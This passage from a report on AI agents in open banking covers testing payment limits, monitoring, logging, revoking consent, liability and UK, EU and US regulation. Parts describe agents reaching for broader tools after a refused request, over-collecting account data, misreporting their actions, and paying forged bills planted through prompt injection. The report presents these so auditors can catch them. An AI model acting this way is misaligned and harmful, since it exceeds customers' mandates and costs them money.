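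Payment limits are cheap to test. The customer sets up a trial consent for the electricity supplier with a maximum of £1 per payment and £2 per month. The month should run from the start of the consent, because the bank might otherwise reduce the first month's limit. The auditor then sends four orders:

1. £1.01, which the bank should refuse because it is above the maximum per payment.
2. £1, which should go through.
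3. Another £1, which should also go through.
4. 1p, which the bank should refuse because the total would reach £2.01.

The test costs £2, which goes towards the electricity bill. The auditor should then cancel the trial consent and confirm that the real one contains the right figures.

Open Banking Limited provides tools, listed in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, for checking interfaces against the UK standard. They can help find faults in a bank's interface, but they can't show whether a company has requested too much access or given its agent the wrong token.

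Testing requests one at a time can also miss what an agent does between them. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for technology auditors, argues that auditors must test an agent's whole sequence of actions, including unexpected ones. In the household's case, the auditor could block the balance request and watch what the agent does next. The agent should wait or report the fault, but it might try a broader request instead, since models in the study by Yang and colleagues often turned to more powerful tools after a failure.

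Dimitriadis recommends reassessing the controls after a company updates the model, connects a new tool, changes the agent's instructions or gives it a broader mandate. The depth of the review should depend on the risk. A new email connection needs a much closer review than a reworded greeting, even if the bank permissions stay the same, because it lets the agent read text from strangers.

### Step 3: Watch what the agent does within its permissions

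An agent can pass every refusal test and still collect far more data than its task needs. FDX gives the example of an agent with permission to read a current account. It starts requesting data every five minutes instead of once a day, and each time downloads the full transaction history instead of just the new entries. The permission covers every request, so a fixed limit on requests may not catch the pattern.

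Suppose the account has three transactions a day and the agent may read 13 months of history, or about 1,185 transactions. A request every five minutes makes 288 a day, so the agent downloads about 341,000 transaction records to learn of three new ones. A useful measure is therefore:

records downloaded ÷ new records

This stays close to one for an agent that fetches only new entries, but here it is nearly 114,000. A company could set an alert at ten, for example, after allowing for the first download, which has to include the history.

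The cap of four unattended readings a day would stop this agent from requesting data every five minutes while the customer was away. It would still allow four full downloads a day, with a ratio of about 1,580. Frequent requests matter even if an agent can see only the balance, because it can infer payments from changes in the balance.

The agent in FDX's example may have no memory of its last download, or be retrying after an error, rather than acting maliciously. A sensible first response is to slow it down and look for the cause, because suspending it immediately could leave a bill unpaid.

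The company that runs the agent is better placed than the bank to monitor it. The bank sees the requests but usually not the instruction behind them. It can't tell whether the customer asked for a year of spending or the agent fetched it without a reason. For the household, the company's software should raise an alert if the agent:

- reads the balance more than once in a day
- pays twice for the same bill
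- pays the full £180 when the bill is lower
- repeatedly sends requests that the bank refuses.

An agent that keeps trying to read a savings account it has no permission to see has either misunderstood its task or followed someone else's instructions. These attempts are easy to ignore because the limits block them. An ordinary program should monitor for them, and the agent should not be able to switch it off.

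FDX says that adjusting controls in real time to an agent's behaviour is an unsolved problem. This is easier for a household agent with five known operations, because the designer can write down its normal behaviour. A general assistant has no fixed normal behaviour, so its alerts will either miss more unusual activity or interrupt the user more often.

### Step 4: Check the record

For any payment, the company should be able to show who authorised it and which agent made it. FDX divides an agent's identity into three layers: the application and its operator, the language model it uses, and the person who delegated the task. Existing systems typically identify only one of these, if any.

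A record for the electricity payment could cover all three:

```
{
  "time": "2027-02-05T09:02:11Z",
  "customer": "customer-4471",
  "instruction": "Pay the electricity bill",
  "consent": "electricity-2027",
  "operator": "Example Assistant Ltd",
  "agent_version": "payer-3.2",
  "model_version": "example-model-6",
  "action": "Pay GBP 142.30 to Example Energy",
  "reason": "bill-2027-02",
  "bank_reply": "accepted"
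}
```

The software that sends payment orders should write the log, because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. The auditor can then compare the log with the bank statement to find payments that the company failed to record and payments that the agent reported but never made.

The bank's records may not show that an agent was involved. FDX describes a company that replaces its nightly script with an AI agent using the same credentials. The requests look the same to the bank as before, although a language model now decides which accounts to read and how far back to go. The bank still knows which company is responsible, but it may not know this when software logs in with a password. It might see many sessions that go straight to the transaction page and export the data. Some could come from assistants that customers chose and others from thieves, and blocking all the sessions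 would stop both.

### Do agents need their own identity?

The industry disagrees about whether the official route should identify agents separately, and FDX's *Agentic AI & Open Finance* (2026) sets out both positions. Some companies argue that existing arrangements are enough because the company using a bank's interface has already registered and signed a contract, and is responsible for its software, including its agents. In their view, an agent has no independent standing, so giving it an identity adds nothing.

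On the other side, companies argue that a new signal would help trace which agent acted or who ran it. Suppose an aggregator connects 50 companies' assistants to a bank, and one assistant starts downloading full histories every five minutes. If the bank can identify only the aggregator, it may have to slow down all 50. A label for each agent would let the bank stop only the faulty one and tell the aggregator which customers to contact.

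The first position is right that naming an agent shouldn't let its operator avoid blame. The second gives good practical reasons for a label, though the label could identify just the operator and software version. Neither position solves the problem of password access. A legitimate agent could identify itself when it logs in, but a thief's software would omit the label or copy another agent's.

A label also doesn't prove that the customer authorised anything. FDX notes that many "know your agent" products verify the agent but pay less attention to linking it to a person. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, told Daly that banks are right to limit or block agents that lack verifiable credentials for their identity and mandate. The alliance is working with other standards bodies on digital credentials that people could store and share. An agent could then show that a verified person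 had authorised it to do certain things within set limits.

FDX reports that Sean Estrada of the payments company Stripe warned at its webinar that customers would have a worse experience if each bank kept its own register of trusted agents. An agent approved at one bank might be rejected at another. Hong Kong has begun testing ways to identify agents in payments, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests 'Know Your Agent' Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026), but no common standard for agents reading bank data seems to exist yet.

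### Step 5: Withdraw the access

A UK customer can withdraw access in two places. The company that reads the data provides a consent dashboard, which lists the accounts the customer has connected to it. The bank provides an access dashboard, which lists the companies that can access the customer's accounts at that bank. Open Banking Limited's *Customer Experience Guidelines* (2021) explains that these dashboards are for viewing, refreshing and revoking access.

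If a bank also offers an account information service, Open Banking Limited recommends calling the consent dashboard "Open Banking connected accounts" and the access dashboard "Open Banking connected services", names that are easy to confuse. It also points out that a dashboard's position may not matter if customers don't know it exists. The company behind an agent should show customers where to find both dashboards when they sign up.

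The bank's dashboard is the safer place to cancel an agent's access because it doesn't depend on the agent's operator. Open Banking Limited says the dashboard needs to cover funds checks and long-lived permissions to pay, as well as permissions to read account data. But the household has separate consents for the balance, the transactions and the electricity payments, and cancelling one leaves the others active. The bank may also list them under the name of the approved company that connects to it, which the customer may not recognise. A designer should add a single button that cancels all the consents and works even if the agent has stopped responding.

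Cancelling consent can have side effects, such as an unpaid electricity bill. Payments NZ's *API Centre Customer Experience Guidelines* says banks should advise customers to ask the third party about the consequences. An agent's operator could instead list them before the customer confirms: "Your next electricity bill is due on 5 March and we will not pay it."

Once the consent is cancelled, the auditor should use the old tokens to repeat the requests that worked in step 2. All of them should fail. If the customer ever shared a password, they also need to change it and log out other devices, because withdrawing an open-banking consent doesn't affect a password. Changing the password doesn't normally cancel the consents either.

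### If the customer forgets to cancel

Periodic checks limit how long a forgotten agent can keep reading an account. In the UK, the company with access must ask the customer to reconfirm their consent every 90 days, and must stop reading the account unattended if they don't. Reconfirming usually doesn't require the customer to authenticate at the bank again. In the EU, the bank must repeat strong customer authentication at least every 180 days.

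The UK relies on the company to count the 90 days and stop reading the account if the customer hasn't reconfirmed. The EU's interval is longer, but the bank can enforce it by refusing further requests. An auditor in the UK should therefore let a test account pass 90 days without reconfirming, then check whether the company stops reading it.

Neither check covers a variable recurring payment, which can continue until its end date. The designer could add a similar check by having the agent's operator stop payments unless the customer confirms every three months that they still want them. The operator would need to send several reminders before stopping payments, so that a customer on holiday didn't miss a bill.

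### What remains after the token stops working

Revoking a token stops new data from reaching the company but doesn't delete what it already has. This was true before AI agents. As FDX points out, someone who disconnects a payments app from their bank probably doesn't expect the app to delete their account number.

When a company uses an agent, it is harder to tell what customer data the company still has. FDX describes an agent that has put six months of transactions into a vector store, a database that can be searched by meaning. After the customer revokes access, the agent still consults the store to answer questions. The agent may also hold summaries, such as "spends about £400 a month on food and has recently missed a loan payment", which would remain even if the original transactions were deleted.

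The auditor should make a list of every place where bank data can end up:

| Place | What it may contain | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction database | Copies of the bank's records | The company can delete one customer's records, including backups in time |
| Conversation history | Figures the agent has quoted | Deleting the connection also deletes these, or the customer can do it separately |
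| Agent's memory | Summaries and guesses about the customer | Each entry records which data it came from |
| Logs | Requests, replies and errors | They record that the agent read a balance, but not the balance |
| Model provider's systems | Whatever the company sent for processing | The contract limits storage and training |

The designer should decide at the start whether to label each memory with its source. Without labels, the company can't tell which summaries came from the bank and which from something the customer said, so it may have to delete the agent's entire memory to be sure the bank's data is gone.

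The last place in the table is the hardest to inspect. Suppose a budgeting company fetches transactions from the bank and sends them to another company's language model to sort into categories. FDX calls this the "third hop". The model provider may have no agreement with the bank and may not appear on either dashboard, so the customer can't revoke its access there. The budgeting company has to get the provider to delete the data.

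The company can avoid much of this problem by sending less data to an outside model. FDX suggests asking the model to categorise a merchant code without including the customer's transaction. The company could also run a model on its own computers or the customer's device. An auditor can check what is sent by recording the data that leaves the company's systems during a test and searching it for the test customer's name, payees and amounts.

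An agent that works through a web browser tends to collect more data than it needs. Claude takes screenshots of the pages it works on, and Anthropic warns that everything visible becomes part of the conversation. If a customer asks Claude for a balance and the page also shows recent purchases, the screenshot includes both. Anthropic also saves sessions from the browser's side panel to the user's history. The company recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking.

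Training a model on transactions is even harder to reverse. The transactions may influence the model's internal parameters, and the provider can't delete that influence as it would delete a row from a database. The practical safeguard is a contract, signed before the company sends any data, that forbids training on it.

Another test can reveal data that a company has failed to delete. Before revoking access, the auditor makes a small payment with an unusual amount and reference, such as £3.17 for "blue heron", and lets the agent read it. After the company says it has deleted everything, the auditor opens a new conversation and asks about the payment. If the agent gives the correct details, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the payment may still be in a store that the agent didn't search, so the auditor should also search the databases and logs directly for "blue heron".

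## Who bears the loss, and what regulators propose

Open-banking customers rely on the law as well as on access tokens, which can stop a payment but can't refund one. The law requires the companies that handle customers' data and payments to identify themselves and submit to supervision, and it sets out who must refund an unauthorised payment. All or none of these rules may apply to an AI agent's operator, depending on how the agent reaches the account.

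| How the agent reaches the account | Whom the regulator supervises | Whom the bank can pursue over a faulty payment |
|---|---|---|
| The operator holds its own payment licence | The operator | The operator, which must have insurance |
| The operator works through a licensed payment company | The payment company | The payment company, which may then claim from the operator under their contract |
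| The agent logs in with the customer's password | Possibly no one | Possibly no one |

Nearly 1,200 UK firms are authorised or registered to provide payment services or electronic money, according to the UK government. Mills points out that the UK has no register of companies that operate AI agents. An agent without a verified identity can therefore contact a firm to start a payment, and the firm can't distinguish it from an impersonator. Open banking mostly avoids this problem because the bank knows which licensed company sent the order.

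The FCA looks at what an agent does, so its operator can't escape supervision by calling itself a technology provider. Albu lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. Mills notes that the Law Commission has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so an agent can't owe anyone money and a customer can't sue it.

### Three ways a payment can go wrong

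The table shows how existing law would probably apply to the household's agent, which is allowed to pay one electricity supplier up to £180 a month. Courts don't seem to have ruled on such cases yet.

| Payment | Who probably pays in the UK | Who probably pays in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the mandate | The bank, which can claim from the payment company if that company was at fault | The customer, if the agent had their password; otherwise probably the bank |
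| Inside the mandate, but unwanted | The customer, unless the supplier or operator repays them | The same |
| Caused by prompt injection | The bank if the payment was outside the mandate; otherwise unsettled | Unsettled |

### A payment outside the mandate

Suppose the agent sends £150 to a company other than the electricity supplier, and the bank wrongly lets the payment through. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. This customer consented to neither, so the bank normally has to refund the £150 by the end of the next business day after learning of the payment. If the payment initiation service was responsible, it must compensate the bank.

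The customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake, but must report it without undue delay and within 13 months. PSD2 gives customers in the EU much the same protection.

The bank's duty depends on the limits in the consent it holds. The household's £300 minimum balance exists only in the operator's software, so the bank can treat a payment that breaches it as authorised. The same is true of an overall limit across several mandates. In both cases the customer would have to claim from the operator, which is a good reason to put as many limits as possible in the consent the bank holds.

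Sharing a password weakens the customer's position. UK customers must take reasonable steps to protect their login details, and can bear the whole loss if they fail to do so through gross negligence (very serious carelessness). It is unclear whether giving a password to a well-known AI assistant would count as gross negligence.

American law is tougher on customers who share passwords. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, generally limits a customer's liability for transfers that someone else made without permission. But the limit doesn't apply if the customer gave that person a card, code or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

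A customer who gives an agent their bank password would probably bear the loss from a disputed transfer. A customer who approved a limited token at the bank has a better case, because they never handed over general access. Even then, it isn't settled whether the "person" who made the transfer is the agent's operator, or whether the customer made it using software.

### A payment the mandate allows but the customer didn't want

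The agent might pay £180 for a £120 bill, or pay the same £90 bill twice. The customer agreed to payments of this size to this supplier, so the bank has followed the instructions it was given and normally owes no refund in the UK, the EU or the US.

The supplier should return the extra money or credit it to the next bill. If it doesn't, the customer may have a claim against the agent's operator. In the UK, a company that sells a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, and can't remove that duty in its terms. Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has said that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. (The DRCF is a forum of four UK regulators.)

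The customer may still struggle to prove carelessness. Paying a bill twice looks like a clear failure, but breaching the £300 minimum to pay on time could be a reasonable choice that the customer dislikes. The operator's log and the customer's original instruction would be important evidence. If the customer runs a free, open-source agent on their own computer, there may be no company to claim from.

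A household that pays its electricity bill by direct debit has better protection than one whose agent pays it by variable recurring payment. Under the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, the bank must give a full and immediate refund if the supplier or the bank makes an error. Payment law also gives customers a right to a refund of some unexpectedly large payments, but only if the payee initiated them. A variable recurring payment probably doesn't qualify, because the payment initiation service acts for the customer. A payment scheme's own rules could add protection, so a designer should read them before moving a bill from direct debit to an agent.

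### A payment caused by prompt injection

If hostile text leads an agent to exceed its mandate and the bank pays anyway, a UK customer should get a refund, as for any other unauthorised payment. The case is harder when the agent has a broad mandate. For example, an agent allowed to pay any emailed bill of up to £1,000 might receive a forged plumber's bill and send £900 to a criminal.

If an agent pays a forged bill, the bank could argue that the customer authorised the payment, since the token was valid and the amount was within the limit. The customer could reply that they agreed to pay only genuine bills. The law doesn't clearly settle this.

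If the payment counts as authorised, the customer might seek a refund under the UK's rules on scams in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have normally had to refund victims up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. But these rules cover cases where a criminal deceives a consumer, and in this case the criminal deceived the consumer's AI agent.

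A customer who checked the forged bill and approved it personally would fit the rules much better and would probably get at least £800 back, while a customer who let the agent pay unattended might get nothing. Approving each payment can therefore protect UK customers even when they fail to spot the fraud.

In the US, customers could have a stronger claim when an agent pays unattended than when they send the money themselves. Regulation E generally doesn't protect customers who send money themselves, even if someone tricked them into it. If the agent paid unattended, the customer could at least argue that a criminal caused the transfer without authority. The bank would probably answer that the customer's own agent made the transfer and exceeded its instructions, which leaves the customer liable if they gave the agent their password.

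PSD2 gives no general right to a refund to people who are tricked into paying. The EU's planned reform will require banks to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. This might help a customer who acted on a false message like the one researchers placed in Bunq's app, but it wouldn't cover the plumber's bill.

In all these places, the customer could also claim that the operator was careless. That claim would be strongest against an operator that let an agent read emails from strangers and pay anyone without approval, because the risk is well known.

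### What the Mills Review recommends

The Mills review identifies six building blocks for "agentic finance", in which agents handle tasks from comparing insurance to moving money. It argues that the blocks have to work together, because an agent with good data but no recognised authority to pay still has to stop and ask for approval. Open banking already supplies part of each block.

| Building block | What open banking has | What it lacks for agents |
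|---|---|---|
| Data | Standard access to payment accounts | Access to insurance, pensions and investments |
| Identity | Licensed companies that the bank can identify | A standard link between an agent, its operator and the customer |
| Authorisation and delegation | Consents with limits and end dates | One mandate that several companies can check |
| Payments | Capped payments to a named payee | Unattended payments for general shopping |
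| Liability | Refunds for unauthorised payments | Clear rules on an agent's mistakes |
| Supervision and audit | Supervised companies and consent records | A record of what an agent did across several companies |

Mills wants the FCA to set minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. These include a valid instruction, a link to the customer's identity, and a structured mandate that other companies can verify and the customer can revoke. Companies would also have to show that their controls work in live use and that they can intervene when an agent exceeds its limits.

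The review gives the FCA four possible routes:

1. Write a trusted agent protocol that companies must follow when they build agents.
2. Develop agent standards as part of open finance, which would extend open banking to products such as savings, investments, insurance and loans. Mills recommends this route.
3. Agree on principles with regulators in other countries.
4. Work with other UK regulators on a protocol for the whole economy. Mills accepts that this may go beyond the FCA's powers or capacity.

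The FCA could combine the first two routes or take them one after the other. Open finance would give agent standards a wide reach, but Mills acknowledges that open finance may develop more slowly than AI. According to Payment Expert, the FCA was aiming in March 2026 to have the framework for the first open-finance scheme ready by the end of 2027. Many customers will probably have agents that can pay bills before then.

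The recommendations cover mandates better than losses. A verifiable mandate would help show whether a payment was within the customer's limits, but the household's agent can overpay a bill without exceeding them. Mills asks the FCA to clarify how existing rules allocate responsibility, but makes no proposal about who should repay the money.

### What the UK government and the FCA plan

The UK government accepts that the Payment Services Regulations, which predate today's AI agents, may not fully accommodate them. In a consultation published on 14 July 2026, it asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, and whether the legal definitions of account information and payment initiation services are still suitable. New definitions could settle whether an agent's operator needs its own licence when it works through another company.

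One proposal would directly help bill-paying agents by giving payment initiation services a legal right to lodge a mandate for a series of payments with a customer's bank. The government may limit this right to banks that offer current accounts, or to those above a certain size. Banks could charge for the access, except for sweeping. The proposal would make variable recurring payments more widely available, but it includes no rule on who pays when an agent misuses one.

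The FCA announced its own plan in October 2026, in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. The planned framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). These topics closely match Mills's building blocks. In April, Rusu's *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (2026) had already described open finance as a foundation for a more intelligent financial system, which suggests some support for Mills's preferred route.

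Until the framework exists, the FCA expects companies to work out how to apply the current rules. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the FCA, the CMA and the data protection and communications regulators, explains how existing law applies to personal agents.

In November, the FCA told financial companies to consider how they will recognise an agent, check what it may do, and support the customer if something goes wrong. According to Albu, it also asked them to consider whether to accept payments an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. A cautious bank could reasonably respond by refusing agents or asking the customer to confirm every payment. The FCA plans a "policy sprint" on agents with companies and policymakers, which could give banks clearer answers.

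### Where the EU's reforms stand

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed text by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The full Parliament still has to hold its second reading.

Most of the rules are unlikely to apply before autumn 2028. According to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), the rules on checking that a payee's name matches their account, and on who pays if the check fails, will apply six months after the rest. They could help with forged bills, as long as the agent stops when the bank reports a mismatch or passes the warning on to the customer.

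The European Commission now plans to withdraw its proposed Financial Data Access regulation (FiDA), which would open up other financial data, Nolan reported. Negotiations stalled in June 2025, and the Commission circulated a paper in April 2026 to restart them, according to Projective Group's *FiDA back in motion* (2026). The Commission's paper, *Options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026), carried a disclaimer that the Commission had not adopted or endorsed it.

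### Where the US debate stands

Members of the US Congress have started asking about liability. In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster worried about whether there was "legal certainty of what happens when a payment goes off the rails" because of an agent, as quoted in the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Foster expected agents to settle identity and authorisation between themselves, which would make the choice of payment system a minor issue. But that choice can determine who refunds the customer, because Regulation E covers transfers from a bank account, while credit cards have separate rules on disputes.

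The CFPB's review of the section 1033 rule concerns access to data, not who pays for mistakes.

The most relevant technical work is the framework FDX's members are discussing for delegation to agents. A common record of each agent's limits would help an American customer show that a payment exceeded those limits. But FDX can't change Regulation E, so a bank could accept the record and still argue that the customer was liable for giving the agent access.

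### Extend open banking, write new rules or rely on contracts?

Extending open banking to AI agents, as Mills recommends, would build on existing licences, consent records and refund duties. If a payment exceeded the mandate, the household's bank could pursue a supervised company for the loss. But open banking's refund rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, and most of an agent's mistaken payments will probably count as authorised.

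Separate rules for agents could deal with those mistakes directly. Pinsent Masons suggests that the company deploying the AI may have to take some responsibility for keeping each transaction within the customer's limits. It also expects that regulators might create a new category for payment companies that handle agents' payments. But it is hard to decide what counts as an agent, and a customer whose budgeting app pays the wrong amount by following fixed rules has the same need for a refund.

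Regulators could make the operator responsible for certain errors, such as duplicate payments and payments above the bill, whatever software it uses. The mandate's cap would limit the operator's exposure, so operators would have a reason to request low caps. They would also pass some of the cost on to customers and might refuse to handle large or unusual bills.

The remaining option is to leave the matter to card networks and private contracts. Mills reports that Mastercard and Visa are piloting payments by agents. Card networks also have established procedures for disputes, such as those over goods that never arrive. UK open-banking schemes are still working out such procedures for retail payments. For shopping, a card with a low limit may therefore be a better choice today than a bank payment.

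Mills warns, however, that each network or platform would set its own rules on liability and on how customers withdraw permission. The systems now emerging don't work with one another, and small companies would struggle to comply with several. A card network's rules also don't control which bank data the agent can read, so the household would need open banking or something like it for that.

Contracts could also shape access to data. Mills suggests that banks might voluntarily offer their data to agents through MCP, because customers would prefer banks that their agents can reach. But a bank could comply with MCP and still share as little data as possible. Open banking came about partly because banks had too little incentive to share data with competitors, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary access would be enough.

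### Who gains from open financial data

Large technology companies already have many users, advanced AI and a place on people's phones. Mills acknowledges that open finance could speed up their move into financial services instead of helping small competitors. The French bank Crédit Mutuel has called FiDA a Trojan horse for these companies. If one company's assistant becomes the main way people manage money, that company could influence which savings accounts and insurance policies they see.

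Germany proposed excluding large technology groups from FiDA, and the European Parliament and Commission also backed the financial industry's concerns, according to The Irish Times' *EU to block Big Tech from new financial data sharing system* (2025). The banks and insurers that lobbied for restrictions had an interest in keeping out competitors, but their concerns may still be valid.

Excluding the large technology companies that the EU designates as "gatekeepers" from open finance could push some of their customers back to sharing passwords. A ban limited to designated companies could also miss a large AI company that isn't on the list. Arnal and Andersson, in *Should open finance exclude gatekeepers in the EU?*, favour supervising gatekeepers more closely over excluding them.

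UK banks currently have to give third parties basic open-banking access for free. The government wants the FCA to be able to decide whether some of this access should become paid. One possibility is a fee for companies whose requests exceed a high threshold.

The effect of fees on agents would depend on how the FCA counted requests. A company that reads one balance a day for each of its five million customers would make about 1.8 billion requests a year. It could exceed a threshold based on total requests even though it used one of the narrowest permissions available. A threshold per customer would give companies of any size a reason to read accounts less often. Neither threshold would stop a company from downloading a customer's full transaction history in a single request, so fees can't replace limits on what the company may read.
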